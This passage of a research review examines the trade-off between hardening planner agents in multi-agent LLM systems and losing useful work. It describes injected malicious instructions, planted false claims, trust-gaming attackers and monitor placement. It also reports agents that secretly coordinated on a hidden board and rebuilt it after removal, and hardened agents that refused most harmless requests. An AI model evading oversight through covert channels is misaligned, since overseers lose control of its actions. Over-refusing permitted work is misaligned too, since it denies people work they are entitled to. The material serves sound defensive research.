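Epidemic models count only the benefit of making hubs immune, because a vaccinated person gives up very little. But hardening a planner can reduce what the whole system is able to do, because misleading messages reach the planner through the same channel as the ones it needs for its work. Some defences have stopped most errors but also most of the useful work, while others have reduced useful work very little. The loss depends largely on how accurately a defence separates sound messages from unsound ones, and on whether a wrongly blocked message can still get through later.

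### Why vaccination is a poor analogy

A planner that resists influence lacks the precision of a vaccine, which targets a single disease. False claims and correct reports both reach the planner as text from workers. If it ignores all of that text, it avoids the false claim that a program needs "pandas-v2" but also misses the correct report that a function no longer exists.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model shows the size of this loss. As derived earlier, a fully immune hub in a star keeps its first view whatever its workers find. Suppose a planner and five workers choose between two answers, and each gives equal weight to its own first view and to its peers' views. The workers have looked up the question and start with 80% belief in the right answer. The table shows the planner's final belief in the right answer for each of its starting beliefs. In the third column, one worker is an attacker that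 is certain of the wrong answer.

| Planner's first view | Ordinary planner, honest workers | Ordinary planner, one attacker | Immune planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53% | 45% | 40% |
| 60% | 67% | 58% | 60% |
| 90% | 87% | 76% | 90% |

In the top row, immunity turns a right answer into a wrong one even with no attacker. With one attacker, the ordinary planner still ends up closer to the truth than the immune one, because the four honest workers outweigh the attacker. When all workers are honest, immunity helps only if the planner starts above 80%, meaning it is already closer to the truth than they are. With one attacker, that threshold falls to 53%.

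Abedini and colleagues call this the consensus-security trade-off. They add that an honest agent can do harm if it is stubborn and less competent than its peers, because stubbornness gives its view extra weight. At a hub, that weight affects every worker.

How much a planner loses by ignoring its workers also depends on who has the bad information. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some agents in a group a misleading passage and let the group discuss a question. When one of three agents had read the passage, discussion was no more accurate than a majority vote among agents that never talked. When most of the agents had read it, discussion recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy over voting. A planner that starts from a bad source and ignores its workers is in the second situation, where going without discussion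 lowers accuracy.

True messages may also spread less easily than false ones. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tracked true and false testimony through groups of agents. Of the agents that held only the true evidence after one round, 83% had also picked up the false evidence by the next round. Only 38% of those that held only the false evidence picked up the true evidence. Among agents that held both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth. A filter that blocks true and false messages equally often could therefore do more to hinder the spread of true evidence.

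### How a small fault multiplies at a hub

Suppose a hardened planner wrongly blocks 5% of sound messages, and a blocked message ends the task. A task that passes through the planner four times finishes with probability $0.95^4$, or 81%, so the system loses about 19% of its runs. The same fault in one of 30 workers affects only about a thirtieth of the work. Wrongly blocked messages do more damage at a hub because more work passes through it, which is also why it is attractive to protect.

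The loss is larger still if the planner needs a report from each of its 30 workers. The chance that it wrongly blocks at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

These figures apply only if a wrong block is final. If the sender can retry once, and the retry has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, a sound message fails only 0.25% of the time. Four passes then lose 1% of runs instead of 19%. But the retry must differ from the original, or the same check will probably reject it for the same reason.

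### Defences that stop the work as well as the error

Because a system can avoid every error by producing nothing, Xie and colleagues also counted safe completions, the runs whose product was usable and free of the planted error. They compared their message-checking layer with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own output before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages between agents. A control-flow guard (CFG) checks whether one agent may hand over to another, and looks for a different route if it may not.

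| Defence | Free of the error | Free of the error and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% |
| CFG | 76% | 16% |
| Checking layer, screening only | 89% | 88% |
| Checking layer, hub claims verified | 93% | 91% |
| Checking layer, all claims verified | 94% | 93% |

AGrail and CFG do fairly well in the middle column but very poorly in the last. In the LangGraph star, when the false claim sounded like official policy, both kept 90% of runs free of the error but completed none of them. Hub verification completed 86% of runs in the same setting, and every run it kept free of the error was usable.

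The damage occurred even when the threat was small. In the AutoGen mesh, a plainly worded false claim reached the product in fewer than 2% of undefended runs. AGrail kept every run clean but completed only 8% of them, compared with 97% for self-reflection, so nearly all the work AGrail stopped was useful.

Part of the difference probably comes from how much each defence rejects at once. The checking layer rejects single claims, so the rest of a message can still get through. AGrail accepts or rejects the whole message. CFG acts on the handover between agents, so a rejection can break the sequence of work. Xie and colleagues also adapted AGrail and CFG to a job they weren't built for, and the original designers of those systems might have got more completed runs out of them.

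Average token use per safe completion also understates the tokens needed when completion rates are low, because it leaves out failed runs. By this measure, AGrail used about 20,000 tokens and hub verification used 31,000. If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, and an operator repeats each task until one run succeeds, AGrail needs about 180,000 tokens per usable result and hub verification needs about 34,000.

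### The security tax

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how safeguards affect cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager called Atlas. Once the agents were at work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction to mix chemicals that would explode. They never sent it directly to Atlas or to the agent that controlled the laboratory robot, so it could reach them only through other agents. They ran each combination of model and defence 36 times.

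Two of the four defences were general safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread of those messages. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive version the agent only refused, and in the active version it also warned the others. None of the remembered requests involved explosions. One asked the agent to send the laboratory microscope to an outside address.

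In a separate test, agents with realistic message histories received requests that were odd but harmless. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

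Both sets of instructions raised safety by about 11 points but lowered cooperation by 26 to 35 points. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was the extreme case. With active instructions, it never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. With the passive vaccine, it also never caused an explosion, and it still accepted 92% of harmless requests.

So the loss of capability is avoidable, at least sometimes. A worked example probably helps an agent recognise a malicious request, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual. In this respect, the false memories are more like real vaccines than an immune hub is. But they didn't work reliably on every model. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

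How much a planner loses from hardening depends on how often sound reports look odd. If 5% of them do, and passive instructions make the planner refuse an extra 35% of those, it loses an extra 1.7% of sound reports. Over four passes without recovery, this affects about 7% of runs. The share of odd reports would be higher in research or debugging, where a surprising finding is often the most valuable one.

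This is only a rough guide to the effect of hardening a hub. Peigné and colleagues gave the defences to all seven agents, not just to Atlas, and they note that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of working well together. Their models also date from 2023 and 2024. Becker and colleagues, working with three open-weight models, recommend prompting agents to be sceptical as a low-overhead first defence. The two findings are compatible, because doubting a misleading passage on a quiz question does little harm, whereas refusing another agent's unusual request can stop a joint task.

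Later defences try to prevent damage rather than cut off agents afterwards. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates the effect of messages before agents receive them. Under attack, its accuracy was on average 12% higher than the strongest rival defence's, and attacks succeeded 67% less often. These results show that a better defence can improve both safety and performance during an attack. They don't show how the defence affects performance when there is no attack, which would require a comparison with no defence at all.

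A defence that works against one threat may not work against another. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested four defences in a common framework. Two of them checked each action an agent took, and these cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 points on coding tasks that combined several problems. The same two gave no measurable protection against colluding agents, and none of the four worked against every attack tested. An operator worried mainly about collusion would therefore gain little from adding such checks.

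The performance lost to hardening also follows no simple rule across designs. The post *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes tests of many roles, layouts and memory settings on six models. Security did not correlate with performance, and the safest layout in one environment was the riskiest in another. An operator therefore can't assume that a weaker system is safer or that a strong planner will resist attacks.

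### The planner as a source of error correction

The best argument against restricting planners is that they catch errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In another, a planner assigned the work and reviewed the results. All the systems were allowed the same amount of computing.

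| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to one agent, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The planner beat independent agents on five of the six sets of tasks. But it clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, where workers could study company filings, news and operations separately. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, while the team used its budget discussing these steps. The results for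 software repair and command-line tasks are less certain, because each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

People often quote two other figures from this study, an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 with a planner. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produced while working, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't show that a planner makes a system four times as reliable. Based on average success rates, independent agents failed 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, and agents with a planner failed 1.01 times as many. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

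A planner therefore modestly reduces failures compared with unchecked workers, from 63% to about 54% of tasks. This advantage seems to come from catching missed information and contradictions. Agents failed to use information they already had in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% with a planner, while contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. A planner has to read and compare its workers' reports to catch such errors, so an immune planner, which ignores those reports, loses this benefit.

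*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a planner as a checker that detects each worker's error with a fixed probability $d$. It assumes that errors are independent and that a single surviving error ruins the result. Suppose each worker's part is wrong with probability $e$. To include the cost of hardening, suppose also that the planner rejects a correct part for good with probability $f$, and that it repairs the errors it detects. Each part then comes out right with probability

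$$(1-e)(1-f) + ed,$$

and the planner improves the result only if $ed > (1-e)f$.

With 30 workers, $e = 1\%$ and no checks, 26% of tasks fail. A planner that catches three quarters of the errors and never rejects good work cuts this to 7%. If it also rejects 1% of correct parts, 31% of tasks fail, which is worse than having no checks. Correct parts are 99 times as common as wrong ones here, so a low rate of false alarms can outweigh a high rate of detection. The checks stop helping once the planner rejects more than about 0.8% of correct parts.

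### Is the planner where the ability lies?

Hardening a planner reduces a system's performance more if that performance depends mainly on the planner. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a star network with a planner at the centre and three specialised workers. They varied the planner and the workers separately, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and switching explicit reasoning on or off for each role. The table shows accuracy with 8-billion-parameter models in both roles on GAIA, a test of assistant tasks that need tools, and on AIME, a mathematics competition.

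| Which agents reason step by step | GAIA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Workers only | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| Planner only | 23.0% | 55.0% |
| Both | 24.8% | 55.0% |

When the planner used reasoning, the size of the workers made little difference. On GAIA, the 8-billion-parameter planner scored 23.0% with the smallest workers and 23.6% with the largest. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such systems. Its reasoning does limit them, but it is unclear whether its size does. With reasoning turned on for every agent, a 32-billion-parameter planner scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

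*OptAgent* (2026) tested agents for running buildings in 25 pairings of five planner tiers with five worker tiers, and found that accuracy depended mainly on the planner. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) found that most of the models it tested could not keep delegating over many steps, so an operator who wants a planner that is both capable and hard to mislead may have few candidates.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found the reverse on web research. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak planner did better than weak workers under a strong planner. With Anthropic's models, a weak planner with strong workers also beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. This may be because web research leaves much of the difficult searching and reading to the workers. If so, hardening the planner would reduce ability less in a research team than in a team whose planner has to work out the solution.

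The planner's contribution may also shrink as models improve. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), adding a planner raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate on one business platform by 6.8 points but lowered the stronger Opus 4.6's on another. Kim, Gu and colleagues likewise found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. For such tasks, there may be little reason to use a planner, let alone harden one.

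These results favour hardening measures that add reasoning over ones that take information away. Abedini and colleagues suggest telling agents to think step by step before they accept a peer's claim. Doing so could make a planner better at planning as well as harder to mislead, though no experiment here has measured both effects together.

### Delay at a hub that checks everything

Every check at the planner also takes time, and the delay grows faster than the length of the check. In a standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and handling times, a report spends on average

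$$T = \frac{t}{1 - t/a}$$

waiting and being handled, where $t$ is the average handling time and $a$ the average gap between arrivals.

Suppose each of 30 workers sends a report every ten minutes, so one arrives every 20 seconds on average. If the planner needs 12 seconds per report, workers wait an average of 30 seconds for an answer. Adding a 6-second check increases handling time by half but raises the average wait sixfold, to three minutes. If each report needs 20 seconds or more, the queue grows without limit. The planner's speed then limits the team's output, and adding workers only lengthens the queue.

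The checking layer slows even small systems. In one test by Xie and colleagues, undefended runs with four agents took about 41 seconds on average, compared with at least 150 for safe completions with the checking layer. They suggest moving some of the analysis off the message path, which shortens the wait, but agents can then act on a false claim before the check is finished.

Planning adds turns even without security checks. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, teams with a planner needed 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for one agent. However, extra reasoning at the hub can add little time. In Żywot and colleagues' system, reasoning by the planner added only 0.6 seconds per question, because it more than halved the number of tool calls. Reasoning by the workers added 6.1 seconds.

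### When is the cost worth paying?

Let $p_0$ be the chance that a task ends in a damaging cascade without hardening, and $p_1$ the chance with it. Let $L$ be the loss from a cascade, $V$ the value of a completed task, $q$ the share of tasks that hardening spoils, and $C$ the cost of the extra time and computing per task. Hardening is worth its cost if

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > qV + C.$$

The left side is the expected cascade loss avoided, and the right side is the capability lost. Hardening reduces capability on every task but avoids a cascade loss only when an error would otherwise have spread.

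Suppose cascades spoil 2% of tasks and hardening prevents four fifths of them, so that $p_0 - p_1 = 1.6\%$. If the planner wrongly blocks 5% of messages on each of four passes, with no retries, $q$ is about 19%. Ignoring $C$, hardening is then worthwhile only if the loss from a cascade is more than about 12 times the value of a task. That would rule it out for a team that drafts reports, where the worst outcome is usually a wasted run, but it might still be sensible for a team that can delete a customer database. With one independent retry per pass, $q$ falls to 1%, and hardening is worthwhile if the loss from a cascade is more than about 0.6 times the value of a task.

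The measured defences differ just as widely. In the AutoGen mesh with the plainly worded claim, AGrail prevented cascades in less than 2% of runs but lost the work in nearly 90%. It would be worthwhile there only if the harm from a cascade were more than 50 times the value of a task. In LangGraph with the official-sounding claim, hub verification prevented 86% of cascades and made no clean runs unusable, so it was clearly worthwhile in that test.

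Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in every run. If only one task in 1,000 contained such a claim, hub verification would prevent a cascade in about 0.09% of tasks. If the extra time and tokens for these checks were worth a tenth of a task's value, a cascade would have to cause losses of over 100 times the task's value to justify them.

Of these quantities, $p_0$ is the hardest to estimate, because serious cascades are rare and researchers create them on purpose in experiments. $q$ is much easier to estimate, because an operator can run ordinary, harmless tasks with the defence on and off and compare how many succeed. Peigné and colleagues warn that testing only robustness can completely miss a drop in success on harmless tasks, as it would have with the GPT-4o agents that never caused an explosion but refused five out of six harmless requests.

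## Which components should be protected, and what else could the same effort buy?

Counting links finds the planner in most systems, but it can miss a rarely used tool that feeds the planner, and it misses the base model. In tests on small systems, a link's position in the network predicted whether it mattered hardly better than chance, until researchers also measured which messages the agents relied on. An operator could instead put the effort into defenses that don't require a list of hubs. The evidence is best for blocking false claims at every agent. Making all agents somewhat harder to mislead should also help more than making the planner perfect when workers read each other's output. Trust scores and leaderless agreement help under narrower conditions.

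### Five ways to rank components

In the 30-worker example with $d = 4$, each worker reads the planner and four peers. All 31 agents read the search tool and run on one base model. We can extend the example with a package index, a catalogue of software libraries that only the planner consults, perhaps in one task out of 50.

The simplest ranking counts each component's links as a proxy for how often it interacts with others. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, hubs settled on a shared word slightly sooner than other agents. Late in the process, reshuffling every agent's neighbours before each interaction hardly changed this lead, so it came from how often hubs interacted rather than who their neighbours were. An operator with message logs could therefore count messages instead.

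The eigenvector score also takes account of who reads a component. In the epidemic model, it measures how much an error that starts there contributes to early growth. The score of component $j$ is

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i a_{ij}v_i,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads $j$, and $\rho$ is the spectral radius. A component scores high if many agents read it, or if a few high-scoring agents do. Xie and colleagues use a version that adds up the scores of the agents a component reads. The two versions agree when every link runs both ways, but theirs gives a read-only tool a score of zero, because the tool reads nobody.

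A component's position between groups is measured by counting the shortest routes between other components that pass through it. Ranking by role means selecting components that combine, summarise or decide, as Xie and colleagues do in their hub verification. Finally, one can count a component's hidden dependants, which are agents that rely on it, directly or through another agent, and have no other source that could contradict it.

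| Component | Links | Eigenvector score (worker = 1) | Shortest routes through it | Combines or decides | Hidden dependants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 62 | 3.8 | many | yes | 30 |
| Worker | 11 | 1.0 | few | no | few |
| Search tool | 31 | 4.3 | none | no | 31 |
| Package index | 1 | 0.5 | none | no | 31 |
| Base model | 0 | 0 | none | no | 31 |

The planner has the most links, but the search tool has a higher eigenvector score. The package index ranks below an ordinary worker on both measures. Yet if the index wrongly lists "pandas-v2", the planner copies the name into its plan and all 30 workers build on it. The planner can compare a worker's false report with the other 29 reports, but it has nothing to compare with the index.

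Part of the problem is that the eigenvector score gives every link the same weight. If the planner accepts an answer from the index ten times as readily as a claim from a worker, the index should score 4.9, more than the planner. But someone would first have to measure how readily the planner accepts each of them.

Protecting one component also changes the ranking of the others. In the earlier example of three teams of ten, one worker also exchanges messages with two members of another team. With an ordinary planner, that worker lies on 9 shortest routes between other agents, counting tied routes as fractions. If the planner is immune, errors can't pass through it, and the number rises to 90. An operator should therefore rank the components again after each change.

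### Do the rankings find what matters?

Li and colleagues tested methods for ranking links by corrupting the messages on each link in turn and recording how often the final result changed from right to wrong. The table shows the share of successful attacks that began on the links each method would have selected for monitoring.

| Links monitored | Random choice | Network measures only | Network measures plus tests of reliance |
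|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 16.9% | 33.9% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 24.9% | 42.9% |

Network measures alone were barely better than chance. Most of the improvement came from reliance tests, which remove a link or blank out its messages. The best possible 10% of links, chosen with hindsight, would have covered 39.6% of the attacks.

The result doesn't rule out ranking by links. The systems had only a few agents, so 10% of the links meant one or two, and in rings and chains several of the measures are the same for every link. The network score also counted well-connected agents as less risky. In a star network, Wang and colleagues did much better by auditing agents with high network scores than by choosing agents at random. Still, the test on small systems shows that a diagram of the system can't replace measuring what agents rely on.

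How much one agent relies on another depends on who else has the information. In a customer-service task that Li and colleagues used, each agent saw only some of the records, and corrupting a single link succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh. When identical agents debated a question that all of them could see, the success rate averaged at most about 7%. Giving the planner a second source for package names may therefore achieve more than protecting the first.

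Testing for reliance takes many runs. The 30-worker example has 180 links between agents at $d = 4$, so testing each link in both ways on 20 tasks would take 7,200 runs. Replacing the whole output of each agent and tool with filler would take 660 runs. Either test could easily miss the package index. If the planner uses it in one task out of 50, a sample of 20 tasks has only a 33% chance of including a task that uses it. For rarely used tools, an operator has to read the planner's tool list and ask what would happen if each answer were wrong.

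A good ranking is also useful to an attacker. When Li and colleagues corrupted the two top-ranked links together, 48% of attacks succeeded, compared with 35% for two random links. They advise operators to treat the ranking as sensitive.

### Blocking false claims and isolating agents

As mentioned earlier, the message-checking layer of Xie and colleagues did almost nothing without its blocking step. They also removed other parts of the layer, one at a time, and recorded the tokens used:

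| Version of the layer | Runs free of the error | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,700 |
| Without screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,700 |
| Without blocking and rewriting | 3.1% | 35,000 |
| No layer | 2.2% | 7,400 |

In the same setting, the complete layer kept 94% of runs clean in the main test. Without blocking, the checking used nearly five times as many tokens as having no defence. An operator with a small budget should therefore pay for better detection only after making sure that the planner can stop a false claim.

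The 40% figure has a standard deviation of 49 points, as does any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time. Xie and colleagues treat the figure with caution because of that standard deviation, but it isn't a sign that the result is unstable.

Xie and colleagues call the layer's correction step rollback, but it sends a message back before other agents receive it and doesn't restore files or reverse actions. The layer also records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. If "pandas-v2" turns out to be false after several workers have used it, the operator can use this record to find the work that needs repair. Xie and colleagues can also build the record afterwards from old message logs.

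*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) isolates whole agents instead of single claims. It turns each agent's answer into a list of numbers and trains a model to reconstruct the answers and the links between agents over successive rounds. The system treats the agent whose answers and links are reconstructed worst as the most unusual and leaves it out of later rounds. This method doesn't need a list of hubs. However, once most agents have adopted an error, the most unusual agent may be the only one that is right. A flaw that all the agents share would also not look unusual.

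Isolating an agent's messages can also leave other routes of attack open. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists attacks through shared memory as well as through messages and compromised agents.

### Trust that an attacker can earn

Trust weighting reduces the influence of unreliable agents wherever they are in the network. Abedini and colleagues give each agent's messages a trust score equal to the square of the agent's accuracy on the system owner's opening test. An agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64, and one that gets 20% right scores 0.04.

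With Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B, continued updates were enough to contain an attacker that had earned trust first. The other three models recovered less fully:

| Attacker's success rate | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fixed scores | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Fixed scores, attacker earns trust first | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Same attacker, scores updated later | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

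With these models, the system would have been safer against this attacker without trust scores. GPT-OSS, which resisted the attacker best without scores, became the easiest to mislead when the system used them.

The change in the attacker's weight is too small to explain this. If honest agents get 90% of the test questions right, they score 0.81, and an attacker with perfect answers scores 1. In a mesh of six agents, that would raise the attacker's share of each honest agent's attention only from 20% to 24%. The prompt told agents to make the trust scores their main reason for choosing an answer, so they probably deferred to the highest-scoring peer. In effect, the list of scores became a hub that every agent depended on.

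Abedini and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows which questions are the test. An owner can also skip the opening test, give all agents equal starting scores and update the scores using a random 20% of later questions. Against an ordinary attacker, this reduced the attacker's success for four of the five models but raised it from 0.10 to 0.16 for MiniMax. All versions need questions with known answers, which are easier to find for quizzes than for the details of a new software project.

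### More resistant agents, or more of them

An operator could make every agent somewhat harder to persuade instead of making the planner perfect. The equations of Abedini and colleagues allow a direct comparison. Let $\psi$ again be the weight of peers' views in an agent's final view. The table shows an attacker's weight in an honest worker's final view, for six agents that start with $\psi = 0.5$ and weight their peers equally.

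| Situation | No hardening | Planner immune | $\psi$ halved for every honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, attacker is a worker | 6.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Mesh, attacker is a worker | 17% | 14% | 6.3% |
| Star, attacker is the planner | 50% | not possible | 25% |

In the star with an attacking worker, hardening the planner is the better choice. Halving $\psi$ for the planner alone lowers the weight to 2.8%, the same as halving it for all the honest workers, and hardening one agent takes less effort than hardening several. In the mesh, making every agent moderately resistant helps far more than making the planner perfectly resistant. It also offers some protection if the planner is the attacker.

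Abedini and colleagues suggest raising resistance by giving agents strict instructions or basing their answers on verified databases. In their experiments, making honest agents more persuasive produced the most consistent gains. For three of the models, the best results came from combining high persuasiveness with high stubbornness. A persuasive honest agent can compete with the attacker for other agents' attention while staying open to correction.

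More resistance also makes agents give less weight to correct reports. Larger groups avoid this problem but need more computing, and they help least against a bad hub, such as the system's planner. At $\psi = 0.5$, an attacker in a mesh of six agents needs two thirds of the attention to control more than half of the outcome, and in a mesh of 31 it needs 94%. But an attacker at the hub has that control once $\psi$ exceeds 0.40 with six agents, and adding 25 more raises that threshold only to 0.48.

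### Agreement without a leader

If the planner is the weak point, one answer is to do without it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes two problems with groups that have a leader. Several bad leaders in a row can delay agreement, and the group may accept a poor answer because the leader proposed it. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for components that may fail in any way, including by lying.)

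Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a leaderless method called Self-Anchored Consensus. It has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs itself, without relying on how confident they say they are.
3. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
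4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, scores it again, and returns to step 2.

The method assumes that no reliable agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours. It also requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F + 1$ or more neighbours outside its own group. With this much connectivity, filtering can't cut parts of the network off from each other. Every answer an agent keeps also scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because an agent can give a wrong answer a high score.

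A star never meets this condition for $F \ge 1$, because each worker has only one neighbour. Suppose the 30 workers form a ring in which each reads the planner and the two nearest workers on each side. If the ring is split into two halves, no worker has more than three neighbours outside its own half, so $F$ can be at most 2.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with a rival in which agents trust the confidence that senders report. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always claimed full confidence. The HMMT-25 test, from a mathematics competition, used four strong agents and three attackers. These are the results for full meshes with $F = 3$ after six rounds:

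| Questions | Strong agents' accuracy, before and after | Honest majority right | Same, with the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81%, 78% | 78% | 49% |
| MATH-500 | 68%, 72% | 75% | 47% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | 83%, 82% | 83% | 17% |
| AIME 2025 | 74%, 67% | 77% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | 100%, 93% | 93% | 10% |

The method clearly beats the rival, which failed because the attacker lied about its confidence. It is less clear that the agents needed to exchange messages. The strong agents gained little from doing so, and they lost seven points on each of the two competition sets. On HMMT-25, all four answered every question correctly before exchanging any messages, so a majority vote would have been perfect. Weak agents had more room to improve, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%.

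With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, the method needs $n(1 + 2T)$ model calls. Six rounds take 91 calls for seven agents and 403 for 31 agents, while a single vote among 31 agents takes 31. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents, without tools, on questions with one correct answer. They warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. They didn't compare the method with a protected planner, and the method doesn't do a planner's other job of dividing up the work.

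Evidence from other applications is mixed. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, cites one study in which systems built around a shared pool of information were the most prone to cascades, while decentralised ones absorbed local errors. In another study it cites, structured peer review reduced ethical violations by 89%. However, reviews by other coders didn't reliably help the software teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

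### Different models, backups and limits

The measures discussed so far do little about a flaw that every agent shares. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family, because when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a certain situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same.

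Using several models for the workers makes it less likely that most of them start out wrong, but more likely that some do. Suppose the 31 agents run on three models, about ten agents on each, and each model has an unrelated flaw that shows up in 10% of tasks. Most agents then start out wrong in 2.8% of tasks, compared with 10% when all of them use one model. But at least one group of about ten is wrong in 27% of tasks, and its members can pass the error on. Mixing models therefore works best together with something that limits the spread of errors. The drop from 10% to 2.8% will also be smaller in practice, because different models often make the same mistakes.

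*Looking Forward* (2025) argues that AI systems should have backups both within each layer, such as the agents or the hardware, and across layers, but it does not test this proposal. The outages described earlier suggest that a backup helps only if the same cause does not make it fail too and it has enough capacity for the work that moves to it.

Limits can keep a failing component from taking others down even when there is no spare capacity. In the earlier overload example, capping each worker at two queries would keep the load on the search tool at its limit of 60. Engineers also use circuit breakers, which stop requests to a component after repeated failures and try again later. This gives the component time to recover and lets the agents waiting for it move on.

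However, if the agents guess the answer when the search tool is unavailable, the limit turns an overload into a source of false claims. The message-checking layer of Xie and colleagues avoids a similar problem. When rewrites keep failing, it lets the work continue without treating the disputed claim as confirmed.

### How protection can come undone

A checking service that many agents share is a new hub. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Shield to Target* that if the service is overloaded, every agent waiting for its result may have to stop.

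Agents can also create hubs that nobody planned. In mid-2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became the group's planner and assigned jobs to the others.

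Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and that the agents eventually set it up again. Clearing a channel once may not be enough if agents can still write to a place that others read and still have a reason to communicate. The case is weak evidence about deliberate protection, since OpenAI didn't know what it had removed and had switched off its monitoring for these tests. But it means an operator can't map the hubs once and rely on that map afterwards.

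### Which measure for which failure?

The table includes measures from earlier sections, and its last column gives the main reason for caution.

| Failure | Measures with some evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's error spreads through the planner | Verifying claims at the planner and blocking false ones | Xie and colleagues tested this only with basic screening at every agent |
| Errors spread directly between workers | Screening and blocking at every agent; more resistant models or instructions | The tests were short, and resistant agents also take in less correct information |
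| The planner is wrong or hostile | More resistant workers | Adding agents barely helps |
| Agents adopt an error after several others have | Protecting a planner that would otherwise adopt it early | The evidence comes from models and simulations |
| Agents copy a cheat that works | A sound automatic check; early warnings from teammates | Warnings do little after the check has accepted the cheat |
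| Some agents are unreliable, but nobody knows which | Trust scores with continued updates; leaderless filtering | An attacker can earn trust first, and filtering needs many links |
| All agents share a flawed model or tool | A different kind of check, such as running the program; a mix of models | Different models often make the same mistakes |
| A component is overloaded or fails | Spare capacity; caps on requests; backups with separate causes of failure | The evidence comes from other networks and services, not from experiments on agents |
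| Nobody looks after the whole result | A safety lead with authority over all the work; a written safety specification | The gains varied widely between models |
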